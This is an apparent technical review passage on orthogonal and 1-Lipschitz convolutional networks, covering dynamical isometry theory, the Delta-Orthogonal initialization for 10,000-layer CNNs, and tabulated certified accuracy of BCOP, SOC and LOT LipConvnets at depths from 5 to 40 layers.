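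*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) rederives an earlier result that the end-to-end Jacobian can vanish as a power of depth even though the layerwise mean squared singular value approaches 1. One example is a tanh network with σ_w = 1 and no biases. Its variance q has a fixed point at q* = 0, and expanding the recursion for small q shows that the variance approaches zero as 1/(2l). The mean squared singular value at layer l is then about 1 − 1/l, and the product over L layers falls roughly as 1/L. This is much slower than exponential decay, but at 10,000 layers a typical gradient would keep only about 1% of its length.

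### Why tanh can approach isometry and ReLU cannot

The problem with ReLU is that p is fixed. Its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, so half of them are positive regardless of their variance, and rescaling the weights or the network's input doesn't change that share. Each layer therefore adds a variance of 1.

For hard tanh, p depends on q*. If the incoming values are small, nearly all of them fall between −1 and 1, where the slope is 1. Moving along the critical curve towards σ_w = 1 lowers q* and pushes p towards 1. Pennington and colleagues give p ≈ 1 − 1/L as the value at which isometry holds up to depth L. For 200 layers, p is 0.995, which requires a q* of about 0.13. The largest singular value is then about 1.65 instead of 23. Smaller q* values tighten the spectrum further. Smooth tanh behaves similarly, since its slope is close to 1 near zero. Orthogonal weights are also necessary,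 because Gaussian weights on their own contribute a variance of 1 per layer.

Tanh thus gets close to isometry by starting out almost linear. Anil and colleagues' linearity theorem describes this trade-off between isometry and nonlinearity, which MaxMin avoids because it isn't elementwise.

To test whether the spread matters in training, Pennington and colleagues trained networks of 200 layers and 400 units, all with χ = 1, on CIFAR-10 with four optimizers, choosing the best learning rate for each. An orthogonal tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05 learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. For that tanh setting, the choice between orthogonal and Gaussian weights mattered more than the choice of optimizer. The choice of weights made little difference for tanh with σ_w² = 2 or for ReLU, as the theory predicts. In a separate experiment, the number of steps that orthogonal tanh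 networks needed to reach about 25% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%, grew only as √L. This measures the speed of early learning and gives little information about the final classifier.

### The Delta-Orthogonal kernel

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutions, in the limit of many channels and with filters that wrap around the image border. The criticality condition is the same. Independent random weights again cannot give isometry, so they built random orthogonal filters by composing small 2 × 2 blocks, much as BCOP does with trainable blocks.

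Xiao and colleagues tracked the covariance between activations at pairs of image positions in convolutional networks. When a filter's random weights have equal variance at every position, each layer averages this covariance over neighbouring positions. Over many layers, the differences between parts of the image fade, a problem that fully connected layers don't have. On a row of eight positions, the slowest-fading variation is a single cycle across the row. At criticality, a filter three positions wide multiplies it by (1 + 2cos 45°)/3, or about 0.80, at each layer, so about 1% is left after 20 layers.

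Their remedy was to put all the starting weight at the centre of the filter. In a Delta-Orthogonal kernel, the central position holds a random orthogonal matrix H that maps input channels to output channels, and every other position holds zeros. The output at position α then depends only on the input at the same position:

y(α) = H·x(α)

Summing the squared lengths over all positions gives

Σ ‖y(α)‖² = Σ x(α)ᵀHᵀH x(α) = Σ ‖x(α)‖²

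because HᵀH = I. The layer preserves the norm of every image. The gradient goes back through Hᵀ, which is also orthogonal when the channel count stays the same, so its norm survives as well. The overlap problem that Trockman and Kolter stressed doesn't arise, since only one filter position is nonzero. At the start a 3 × 3 layer of this kind acts as a 1 × 1 convolution that never mixes pixels. The other eight positions are still trainable, and once they move away from zero nothing keeps the convolution orthogonal.

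### Ten thousand layers

The test networks had no residual connections, batch normalization or learning-rate decay. Three convolutions reduced the image to 8 × 8 positions (7 × 7 for MNIST), followed by a long series of identical 3 × 3 convolutions with tanh, average pooling and one fully connected layer. The deep versions had 128 channels, so the 10,000-layer networks had about 1.5 billion weights. The datasets had 50,000 or 60,000 training images.

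Xiao and colleagues trained networks with 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 layers, and the number of epochs they needed didn't depend on depth. The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison on MNIST with 4,000 layers, a network initialized with critical Gaussian weights was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, while one initialized with orthogonal weights passed 60% within one epoch and reached 95% in 10,000 steps.

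At initialization, orthogonal filters with spatially uniform variance preserve norms as exactly as Delta-Orthogonal filters do. This made very deep networks trainable, and on CIFAR-10 those with 32 or more layers reached 100% training accuracy, except the 8,192-layer one, which the team stopped early. But test accuracy fell steadily with depth. It was about 70% at 2,048 layers, and the deepest network did only slightly better than a fully connected one.

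Xiao and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy in deeper networks to the blurring, and tested this with five Gaussian initializations that ranged from all the variance at the filter's centre to variance spread evenly. Beyond about 35 layers, accuracy fell faster with depth the more evenly the variance was spread. This supports their explanation, but the experiment used Gaussian weights and showed only that the accuracy curves fell in the predicted order, without measuring what the trained networks lost.

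Even with the blurring fixed, test performance stopped improving with depth. They reported that it levelled off somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers, and going from 1,250 layers to 10,000 neither helped nor hurt. Their best CIFAR-10 result, 89.90%, came from a 50-layer network and was eight points above the 10,000-layer network's. The gap isn't a clean comparison of depths, because the 50-layer network skipped the early downsampling that the deep networks needed for computational reasons, and that downsampling lowers the achievable accuracy. They concluded that residual connections and batch normalization probably help define a good class of models, as well as making networks trainable.

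### Theory at finite width

Mean field theory describes networks in the limit of infinite width, where part of the advantage of orthogonal weights disappears. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. Guillen and Gerken (2026) point out in *Criticality and Saturation in Orthogonal Neural Networks* that the infinite-width NTK is identical for orthogonal and Gaussian weights, so it can't explain why orthogonal weights train better.

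Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, studied the corrections that appear when the width n is finite. In a linear network, a random Gaussian matrix changes a vector's length by a slightly random factor, and over L layers these factors accumulate into fluctuations proportional to L/n. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length, so these fluctuations don't arise. They showed that with orthogonal weights and tanh, the fluctuations of the activations are also independent of depth to leading order in 1/n, but with ReLU they still grow as L/n. In simulations, the corresponding statistics of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) stopped changing at a depth of about 20.

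They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Orthogonal and Gaussian initialization performed essentially the same when depth was small compared with width, and orthogonal initialization did better when depth and width were comparable. A 10,000-layer network with 128 channels is far deeper than it is wide, though the calculation doesn't cover convolutions. The calculation suggests that orthogonal initialization alone should matter much less in a network with a few dozen layers and hundreds of units per layer.

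Guillen and Gerken supplied the missing derivation for the NTK statistics as layer-by-layer recursions. For tanh, the solutions reproduce the levelling-off and closely match simulated networks. The theory still covers only fully connected networks. *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality* (2025) replaces dynamical isometry with a weaker condition and compares initializations on MNIST at depths of 5 to 200. Saxe and colleagues' original definition of dynamical isometry had already allowed isometry on only part of the space.

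### From good starting weights to certified networks

In these nonlinear networks, isometry is a property of the starting weights. Pennington and colleagues tracked the Jacobian's singular values while orthogonal tanh networks trained, and found that isometry lasts for some time and then degrades. A small nonzero q* kept the singular values close together for longer than perfect initial isometry did, and gave the fastest learning and the best test accuracy. Constructions such as BCOP or the Cayley layer produce an orthogonal convolution at every training step. Certified networks that use them therefore preserve gradient norms throughout training, but their weights can't leave the orthogonal set, as the weights of every network in the 10,000-layer experiments could.

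Those experiments do not constrain the Lipschitz constant. The product bound can be large even before training. In the tanh network with σ_w² = 1.05, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of √1.05, so 200 layers give a bound of about 130. Training could increase it much further. If each of 10,000 layers reached a constant of 1.001, the bound would be about 22,000, and certifying a radius of 36/255 would require a margin of about 4,400. Setting σ_w = 1 gives a tanh network a Lipschitz bound of 1 at initialization, but gradients then shrink as a power of depth.

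The training objective also differs. Xiao and colleagues' networks only had to give the correct class the highest score, by any amount, and could enlarge their scores freely. A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of 0.20 for the same radius and must reach it without exceeding its slope limit. Therefore, 100% training accuracy at thousands of layers doesn't show that a constrained network could fit the same images with that margin.

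The plateau in test accuracy, however, appeared without any of these constraints. If certified accuracy also levels off as orthogonal networks get deeper, part of the reason may be that they stack plain convolutions, whether or not their Lipschitz constant is bounded.

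## How certified accuracy changes with depth in plain orthogonal networks

When Singla and Feizi introduced SOC in 2021, they also designed LipConvnet-n, a network with n convolution layers for comparing orthogonal layers at different depths. They trained versions with 5 to 40 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and researchers kept using the architecture in later papers.

### LipConvnet-n and its training recipe

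A LipConvnet with n convolutions has five stages, with widths of 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Each stage has n/5 − 1 convolutions that keep the resolution, followed by one that halves the height and width and doubles the number of channels. A 32 × 32 image therefore shrinks to a single position with 1,024 channels, which a fully connected layer turns into class scores. MaxMin follows every convolution, and there are no residual connections.

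LipConvnet-5 therefore consists of the five downsampling layers and the classifier. LipConvnet-40 adds seven convolutions before each of these downsampling layers. The first added layer widens the image from 3 channels to 32. Every other added layer has inputs and outputs of the same size, so it can be exactly orthogonal.

Adding layers also adds parameters. Going by the layer sizes, a SOC network stores about 17 million filter weights at 5 layers and 39 million at 40. Three quarters of the extra weights are in layers that work on the 2 × 2 grid, where a 3 × 3 filter already covers the whole image. Comparing LipConvnets of different depths therefore also means comparing networks of different sizes.

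Singla and Feizi trained networks of every depth for 200 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by 10 after epochs 50 and 150. They applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to SOC but not to BCOP, whose accuracy it significantly reduced. In the published version of the paper, they add that BCOP otherwise used the settings from its own code repository, including 20 steps of the Björck algorithm, which moves a matrix closer to an orthogonal one at each step.

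Singla and Feizi kept 6 terms of the exponential series during training and 12 for evaluation, so SOC layers are slightly less exact in training. At the end of training, the Jacobians of the filters that go into the exponential had norms below 1.8. At these norms, cutting the series at six terms changes a vector's length by less than half a percent per layer. Over 40 layers, the change could add up to about a fifth of the vector's length in the worst case, which is too little to make gradients vanish.

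### BCOP and SOC from 5 to 40 layers

The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets, as Singla and Feizi reported them.

| Layers | CIFAR-10, BCOP | CIFAR-10, SOC | CIFAR-100, BCOP | CIFAR-100, SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.01 (74.35) | 59.16 (75.78) | 28.67 (42.61) | 27.82 (42.73) |
| 10 | 58.48 (74.47) | 60.82 (76.48) | 27.75 (42.08) | 29.39 (43.71) |
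| 15 | 57.39 (73.86) | 61.30 (76.68) | 26.17 (39.98) | 28.79 (42.93) |
| 20 | 52.10 (69.84) | 61.92 (76.43) | 22.50 (36.13) | 29.18 (43.07) |
| 25 | 49.92 (68.26) | 60.18 (75.19) | 16.34 (28.41) | 28.59 (43.31) |
| 30 | 43.39 (64.11) | 59.04 (74.47) | 14.03 (26.87) | 28.74 (42.90) |
| 35 | 41.72 (63.05) | 58.44 (73.70) | 10.33 (21.71) | 28.31 (42.44) |
| 40 | 38.87 (60.17) | 54.36 (71.63) | 8.66 (19.97) | 27.98 (41.83) |

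BCOP benefits very little from added depth. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy rises by half a point from 5 to 10 layers, then drops by nearly 20 points by 40 layers. On CIFAR-100, the 5-layer network has the highest certified accuracy, and the 40-layer network has less than a third of that.

On CIFAR-100, SOC's certified accuracy stays between 27.8% and 29.4% at every depth, which fits Singla and Feizi's description of its performance as "largely consistent" as layers are added. The description fits CIFAR-10 less well. SOC gains 2.8 points between 5 and 20 layers and then loses 7.6 by 40 layers, with more than half of that loss between 35 and 40 layers. This leaves the 40-layer network 4.8 points below the 5-layer one. The description is more accurate as a comparison with BCOP, which SOC beats by 15.5 points at 40 layers on CIFAR-10.

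Deeper networks also take longer to train. On a single graphics card, 200 epochs of training with SOC took about 1.7 hours for 5 layers, 4.3 hours for 20 and 8 hours for 40. With BCOP, the 40-layer network took over 16 hours.

BCOP collapses in deep LipConvnets but trains well in a deep ResNet. Singla and Feizi put BCOP and SOC layers into standard ResNets, which have residual connections, and trained them for clean accuracy without a Lipschitz bound. In a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, BCOP reached 93.79% and SOC 94.44%, against 95.54% for ordinary convolutions. They conjectured that residual connections let the gradient flow relatively freely, whereas in a LipConvnet it has to pass through every convolution. But passing through layers that preserve the gradient norm shouldn't shrink the gradient, so either BCOP layers lose some orthogonality in practice, or the gradient can keep its norm and still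 be of little use for training. Singla and Feizi note that BCOP has no guarantee on its approximation error, but they did not measure how orthogonal its layers were in the 40-layer network. Besides having residual connections, the ResNets differ from LipConvnets in that nothing limits their Lipschitz constant.

### Clean accuracy falls as well

Certified accuracy can fall because the network misclassifies more images or because it classifies more of them correctly with margins too small to certify. Subtracting certified from clean accuracy gives the share of images that are correct but uncertified. For SOC on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy drops by 7.6 points between 20 and 40 layers, because clean accuracy falls by 4.8 points and the correct but uncertified share grows by 2.8. For BCOP between 10 and 40 layers, clean accuracy falls by 14.3 points and the uncertified share grows by 5.3. In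 both cases, most of the drop in certified accuracy comes from the deeper networks misclassifying more images.

Test accuracy can't show whether deep orthogonal networks underfit, meaning that they fail to fit even their training images. A network can also lose test accuracy because it fits its training images but generalizes badly, as many of Xiao and colleagues' networks with spatially uniform orthogonal filters did. Telling the two apart requires training accuracy at each depth, which neither Singla and Feizi nor the LOT paper reports.

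BCOP did worse with weight decay, which normally helps a network that overfits, so its problem is probably something other than overfitting. But overfitting may account for part of SOC's decline. Xu and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a network trained on the original data. This reduced the drop in SOC's certified accuracy between 20 and 30 layers from 2.8 points to 1.5, and more data usually helps against overfitting. However, if the number of epochs stays the same, a larger dataset also means more weight updates, which would help an undertrained network too.

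### LOT on the same architecture

In 2022, Xu and colleagues trained LipConvnets with LOT layers at the same eight depths. They ran one set with the standard loss and MaxMin, and another with additions that Singla, Singla and Feizi had proposed for SOC. One addition is the learned-angle Householder activation. Another is a loss term that rewards each correctly classified image in proportion to its certified radius. On CIFAR-100 they also used the final layer whose rows have unit length but needn't be perpendicular. Certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent, was:

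| Layers | CIFAR-10, SOC with additions | CIFAR-10, LOT | CIFAR-10, LOT with additions | CIFAR-100, LOT | CIFAR-100, LOT with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.37 | 61.76 | 62.07 | 31.28 | 34.77 |
| 10 | 62.57 | 62.54 | 63.12 | 30.59 | 34.82 |
| 15 | 62.96 | 63.40 | 63.84 | 32.08 | 34.90 |
| 20 | 62.63 | 63.54 | 64.30 | 32.17 | 35.21 |
| 25 | 61.98 | 62.77 | 64.49 | 31.81 | 35.23 |
| 30 | 60.64 | 62.76 | 64.36 | 32.23 | 35.54 |
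| 35 | 61.30 | 62.62 | 63.55 | 31.03 | 34.99 |
| 40 | 59.04 | 62.69 | 63.50 | 30.91 | 34.59 |

LOT avoids the collapse but gains little from depth. On CIFAR-10 without the additions, certified accuracy rises by 1.8 points up to 20 layers, then falls by just under a point and stays at that level. Clean accuracy stays between 77.2% and 77.9% at all eight depths. With the additions, the best network has 25 layers and beats the 5-layer one by 2.4 points. On CIFAR-100, all the LOT networks with additions are within one point of each other.

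Xu and colleagues note that LOT's advantage over SOC is larger in deeper networks, and attribute this to LOT's greater expressiveness. Without the new activation and loss term, the lead grows from 2.6 points at 5 layers to 8.3 at 40. But LOT's own accuracy is only 0.9 points higher at 40 layers than at 5, so the lead grows mainly because SOC gets worse. With them, SOC loses 3.9 points between its best depth and 40 layers, about half of what it loses otherwise.

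The pattern is similar at larger radii. At 108/255, SOC without the additions peaks at 31.08% with 20 layers and drops to 24.13% with 40, below the 27.09% of the 5-layer network. LOT stays between 29.6% and 32.1%. Xu and colleagues also attacked the networks that had the additions, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. This can move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius of 36/255, so the certificates at that radius don't cover the attack. SOC's accuracy under this attack stayed between 26% and 29% up to 30 layers, then dropped to 14.09% at 35 and 11.68% at 40. Certified accuracy at 36/255 barely reflects this drop and is slightly higher at 35 layers than at 30.

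The LOT networks are not strictly plain, which complicates the comparison. Xu and colleagues found them hard to train, especially when deep, so they initialized every layer that keeps the number of channels as the identity. They also replaced the output f(x) of the intermediate layers with the average of x and f(x), a form of residual connection. The average keeps the Lipschitz bound at 1, but it has a smaller norm than x unless f(x) equals x, so these layers no longer preserve the norm exactly.

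At 20 layers, LOT reached 62.14% certified accuracy without the averaging and 63.54% with it. Averaging made little difference for SOC, which reached 61.87% without it and 61.76% with it. Without averaging, LOT and SOC were about level. There is no such comparison at 40 layers, where it would matter most.

Starting from the identity may explain some of LOT's stability. MaxMin leaves a pair alone if it is already in order, so at the start of training most of the added layers pass their input through unchanged. A 40-layer LOT network therefore begins by behaving like a shallow one, and can stay close to that if depth doesn't help. SOC layers can't start from the identity, at least as Singla and Feizi describe them. They rescale every filter to a fixed size before taking the exponential, and only a zero filter (or one much larger than the rescaling allows) gives the identity. Neither paper tests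 whether this difference affects stability.

### The prediction about deeper networks

Trockman and Kolter remarked that orthogonal convolutions might help only in deeper networks, but their certified results came from the seven-layer network of Li and colleagues. They also tried residual networks, including one with nine layers, but could not improve certified accuracy with them. Tripling the width of the seven-layer network and enlarging its filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 61.13%. The best SOC LipConvnet, with 20 layers, reached 61.92%.

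In the LipConvnet results, 40 layers did no better than 20 with any of the three orthogonal layers. These results don't test Trockman and Kolter's remark, which compares orthogonal layers with layers that only bound the norm, because every layer in the depth tables is orthogonal by design. A 40-layer network built from reshaped-kernel layers, which can shrink the gradient, might have done far worse than SOC, in which case Trockman and Kolter would have been right about the advantage of orthogonal layers. They called for such a comparison in very deep networks. They also hypothesized that control over the Lipschitz constant, not orthogonality, helps most. When they lowered the Cayley network's Lipschitz bound from 1 to 0.85, certified accuracy rose from 59.16% to 59.99%, though clean accuracy fell by a percentage point.

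### How much weight the depth curves can bear

The SOC, BCOP and LOT tables give a single figure for each entry, with no spread. Trockman and Kolter's five-run averages give a rough idea of the noise. Their standard deviations are about 0.2 to 0.6 points of certified accuracy on a seven-layer network, so two single runs can easily differ by a point. SOC's 7.6-point fall and BCOP's 20-point fall are far larger than that, but noise could explain the exact depth at which SOC or LOT peaks and most of the ups and downs on CIFAR-100. Deep networks that are hard to train may also vary more between runs than a seven-layer one.

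Xu and colleagues' certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for SOC without the additions match Singla and Feizi's to within 0.06 points at all eight depths. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree that closely, so both tables probably come from the same trained networks and don't count as a replication of the SOC curve.

A bigger weakness is that networks of every depth were trained with the same settings. In Saxe and colleagues' very deep linear networks, the best learning rate shrinks with depth. If something similar holds for LipConvnets, a learning rate of 0.1 could suit 10 layers but be too high for 40. Trockman and Kolter tried five learning rates for each combination of network and layer. A similar search at each depth would show how much of the fall in certified accuracy comes from the settings. Learning rate schedules also differ between the papers. Xu and colleagues first cut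 the learning rate at epoch 100, so their LOT networks trained at the full rate for twice as long as Singla and Feizi's SOC networks.

The images are also small. On a 32 × 32 image, a fifth of the added layers operate on the 2 × 2 grid and another fifth on the 4 × 4 grid, where little spatial structure is left to extract. Extra layers might help more on larger images. Xu and colleagues tested LOT and SOC on the 64 × 64 images of Tiny-ImageNet, but only up to 20 layers. SOC's certified accuracy rose from 19.74% at 5 layers to 21.21% at 10 and stayed there. LOT's rose from 21.44% at 5 layers to 22.21% at 15, then fell to 22.02% at 20. Up to 20 layers, depth was no more useful with larger images and more classes.

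These results date from 2021 and 2022, and later designs are more accurate. They are still the most direct evidence of what happens when a plain orthogonal network gets deeper and little else changes.

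## Training problems that preserved gradient norms leave unsolved

An orthogonal layer keeps the length of the gradient with respect to its activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. But the optimizer updates stored parameters, which an exponential, a matrix inverse or an iterative procedure turns into the filter at every training step. The gradient must also pass back through this conversion, so a 40-layer LipConvnet can train badly even if the gradient reaches every layer at full length.

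### The gradient that reaches the parameters

Take a square layer that computes z = exp(A)x, where A equals minus its transpose, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Near A = 0 the layer is roughly I + A, and the gradient for A is proportional to

g xᵀ − x gᵀ.

The norm of this matrix is proportional to ‖g‖ · ‖x‖ · sin φ, where φ is the angle between g and x. The layer below receives a gradient of norm ‖g‖ whatever the angle, but the parameters receive no gradient if g is parallel to x. Following such a gradient would require changing the output's length, which a rotation can't do. In a layer with thousands of values, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the parameters usually lose little of the gradient.

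Singla and Feizi derived the exact gradient for SOC in 2022. An SOC layer applies its filter repeatedly, once for each term of the exponential series after the first, and the exact gradient is a sum of antisymmetric matrices like the one above, one for each application. They replaced the sum with a single such matrix, built from intermediate results that the forward and backward passes already produce. Together with other changes to the network, this cut the time per epoch by 17% with 6 SOC layers and by 32% with 41. Accuracy barely dropped, so the networks evidently tolerate a slightly wrong parameter gradient.

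### How the parameterization distorts a step

The Cayley transform turns A into (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. If A is a 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and a and −a off the diagonal, the result is a rotation by 2·arctan(a). The slope of that angle with respect to a is proportional to 1/(1 + a²), so it shrinks as |a| grows. In an update, this slope scales both the gradient for a and the change in angle that results from changing a.

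| a | Rotation | Gradient for a, relative to a = 0 | Change in angle per update, relative to a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 143° | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 169° | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

At a = 10 the layer still preserves the norm of activation gradients exactly, but its own parameter barely updates. This is an extreme case, and trained Cayley layers may never reach it.

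The exponential does not distort a single 2 × 2 rotation, because a is the angle itself. It does distort larger matrices, which can rotate several planes at once. If two planes turn by θ₁ and θ₂, the effect of a parameter change that mixes them is multiplied by sin(δ/2)/(δ/2), where δ is the sum or the difference of the two angles. Singla and Feizi found no angle above 1.8 radians in their trained SOC layers (the largest angle is the norm of the filter's Jacobian J), so the factor there is at least 0.54. Their normalization guarantees that no angle exceeds 2.1 radians, which keeps the factor at 0.41 or more.

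That cap includes a multiplier of 0.7, which they chose because it sped up convergence without hurting performance. Without the multiplier, the cap would be 3, and the factor could fall to 0.05. They don't explain the faster convergence. Possible reasons include less distortion and a more accurate series.

LOT's inverse square root and BCOP's Björck iteration both turn a raw matrix V into the nearest orthogonal matrix. Doubling V leaves that matrix unchanged but halves both the gradient and the rotation caused by a given change in V, so the same learning rate rotates the layer a quarter as far. But in directions where V is small, small changes cause large rotations. Because rescaling V doesn't change the orthogonal matrix, the gradient is always perpendicular to V. By Pythagoras, every plain gradient step then makes V a little longer, so later steps rotate the layer less.

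The map from parameters to orthogonal filter distorts each layer's parameter gradient. The distortions in a 40-layer network don't multiply from layer to layer, because the backpropagated gradient passes through the finished filters and bypasses the map. Layers may still learn at very different speeds under a single learning rate. It is a conjecture that this hurts deep networks more than shallow ones.

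### Are the layers orthogonal enough?

Singla and Feizi proved that cutting SOC's series after k terms changes the layer by at most ‖J‖ᵏ/k!. With ‖J‖ = 1.8 and k = 12 at evaluation, the error is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per layer, which is negligible even over 40 layers.

The 6 terms used in training give 1.8⁶/6!, or about 0.047. Taken as a bound on length and compounded over 40 layers, this would allow a gradient to grow to 6.3 times its length or shrink to 14% of it. Both figures are worst cases, and they're far too pessimistic, because most of the error is in the direction of the output and not its length. A plane that should turn by θ has its squared length multiplied by

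1 + θ⁶/360 − θ⁸/960 + θ¹⁰/14400.

For angles up to 1.8, this factor stays between 1 and 1.0095, so at the norms measured after training the short series cannot shorten the gradient. Earlier in training, a layer at the cap of 2.1 could shorten it by 2%, which in the worst case would leave 44% of its length after 40 layers.

The direction error could still matter, because the tested network differs slightly from the one that was trained. An error of 0.047 in each of 40 layers could add up to 1.9 times the length of the features, close to the maximum of 2 for vectors of equal length. But the error falls with the sixth power of the angle, so if every angle were 0.9, it would total about 0.03 over the 40 layers.

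The 2022 results are also evidence against inexact orthogonality as the main cause of SOC's decline. Singla and Feizi kept the SOC convolutions but replaced the last linear layer with a small nonlinear network, and they used a new kind of pooling and the faster gradient. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 was 67.13% with 6 SOC layers and 65.51% with 41. The earlier designs they compared against had peaked at 63.31% with 21 layers and fallen to 55.74% with 41. A network with 41 truncated exponentials can therefore be a much better classifier than the original depth curve suggested. Several things changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show what had limited the deep networks.

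BCOP has no error bound, and it fell much further with depth. It builds each 3 × 3 filter from five smaller pieces, which it gets from raw matrices with the Björck iteration. Prach and colleagues (2024) give the step in the technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*: A becomes A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)). Each step changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, which moves it towards 1. If the raw matrix has been scaled so that its largest singular value is 1, the others develop like this:

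| Starting singular value | After 3 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.323 | 1.000 |

The BCOP networks in the depth comparison used 20 Björck steps. In the published version of the SOC paper, Singla and Feizi also tested BCOP with 30 steps, but they kept 20 for the other results. By the arithmetic above, the extra ten steps matter only for singular values that start below about a thousandth of the largest. Prach and colleagues say that 3 steps in training and around 15 at inference are often enough, so too few Björck steps probably don't explain a 20-point fall. Singla and Feizi also worry that errors in BCOP's intermediate matrices (projectors) carry over into the finished filter. Computing the smallest and largest singular values of each layer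 in a trained 40-layer BCOP network would show whether its layers are close to orthogonal.

Weight decay doesn't explain the fall either, because the BCOP networks trained without it. Singla and Feizi give no reason why it hurt BCOP. In an ordinary layer, weight decay limits how strongly the layer can respond to its input. But shrinking a raw BCOP matrix doesn't change the nearest orthogonal matrix, so the only direct effect is that later updates rotate the layer further. The same is true of SOC, which rescales its filter before taking the exponential. Weight decay may therefore have hurt BCOP by making the steps too large, so the harm is weaker evidence against overfitting than it would be in an ordinary network.

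### Equal gradient lengths and uneven curvature

A gradient of the right length can still be hard to follow. Suppose each of L layers rotates the plane by its own angle, so that the network rotates it by the sum, and the loss is half the squared difference between that sum and a target angle. The gradient is the same for every layer, namely the current error. But all the layers move at once. With learning rate η, one update multiplies the error by

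1 − ηL.

At a learning rate of η = 0.1, each update halves the error with five layers, and a single update removes it with ten. With twenty layers, the error changes sign at every update but never shrinks. With forty, it triples in size at every update and training diverges, even though every gradient in this example keeps its length exactly. The curvature of the loss along the direction in which all layers turn together grows with the depth L, so the largest usable learning rate shrinks as 1/L. Saxe and colleagues found the same scaling in deep linear networks.

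The threshold of 20 layers doesn't apply to a real LipConvnet, whose loss has a different scale. The 1/L scaling could still matter, because Singla and Feizi used the same learning rate at every depth. Lowering the rate completely fixes the toy problem. But in a real network, some of what remains to be learned may lie in directions with little curvature, where a rate low enough for the high-curvature direction makes progress slow.

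On this view, a BCOP network is effectively deeper than its layer count. BCOP builds each 3 × 3 filter from five orthogonal pieces, so a 40-layer network multiplies about 200 matrices, all of which change at every training step. SOC uses one exponential per layer. This difference could explain why BCOP's performance peaks at 10 layers on CIFAR-10 and SOC's at 20, but nobody has tested whether it does.

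A comparison by Prach and colleagues suggests that BCOP can work at some depth with better training settings. They tested seven kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer in networks of 26 convolutions, in up to four sizes each. For each layer type and size, they tried 16 random combinations of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the best certified accuracy on held-out images. BCOP's largest network ranked 14th of 27 on CIFAR-10, ahead of every Cayley network and the smallest SOC network, but at each size BCOP ranked below SOC. They didn't vary depth, so the comparison can't show how much better settings would reduce BCOP's fall with depth.

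The gradients of different images can also come to point in different directions, so that the average used for the update shrinks even though each image's gradient keeps its norm. When MaxMin swaps a pair of values for one image but not for another, the two corresponding gradient entries end up in opposite places, and that part of the images' gradients no longer points the same way. As a rough estimate, suppose two images start with the same gradient at the output, and the swaps differ for 5% of pairs in each layer. The cosine of the angle between their gradients is then 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, after 10 layers and 0.13 after 40. An average over many such images would be 77% as long as the individual gradients after 10 layers but only 36% as long after 40. The 5% is only an assumption, and the effect would be smaller if similar images shared features more consistently across layers.

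### Measurements in trained networks

Direct measurements of gradient norms are scarce, and the clearest one comes from a layer that isn't an orthogonal convolution. The Sandwich layer puts a ReLU between two weight matrices whose joint parameterization keeps the whole layer 1-Lipschitz. While training a small network, Prach and colleagues recorded a gradient norm of 0.18 at the final linear layer and 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ at the first convolution. Each block of five layers cut the norm by a factor of 10 to 15, so a layer kept about 60% on average. They left Sandwich out of their main results because of this attenuation, which exact orthogonality would prevent. Singla and Feizi reported accuracy and training time for their LipConvnets, but not gradient norms or training loss.

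Prach and Lampert checked for orthogonality in a network of almost-orthogonal layers, which encourage orthogonality but don't guarantee it. For the third layer of a trained network, they computed part of JᵀJ, which would be the identity matrix if J were orthogonal. Most off-diagonal entries were very close to zero, but a few were clearly not, so some pairs of columns weren't perpendicular. Suppose two columns of equal length have a cosine of 0.1 between them and are scaled so that no vector gets longer. Vectors in one direction then keep their full length, while vectors in another keep 90% of it. A gradient that lay along the weaker direction in all 40 layers would keep only 2% of its length, but a typical gradient lies mostly in directions that preserve length.

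A layer described as orthogonal may not be orthogonal as implemented. Prach and colleagues tested the released implementation of ECO, another explicitly constructed orthogonal convolution, and found that individual layers did not have a Lipschitz constant of 1. They also measured how far a batch of images spreads around its mean after each layer. The spread increased in the ECO network, which cannot happen if every layer is 1-Lipschitz. Both checks can detect layers that stretch their inputs, but they do not detect layers that only shrink some directions, and such shrinking would attenuate gradients.

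### Changing the updates or the layers

Updating the orthogonal matrix directly avoids the distorted steps. Given the gradient G for an orthogonal matrix Q, the optimizer keeps only the antisymmetric part Ω of QᵀG and replaces Q with Q·exp(−ηΩ), which is also orthogonal. A step of a given size then rotates Q by the same amount wherever Q is, so the flat region in the Cayley example disappears. The curvature problem remains. The toy network used plain angles as its parameters, so its steps were already undistorted, and it still diverged at 40 layers.

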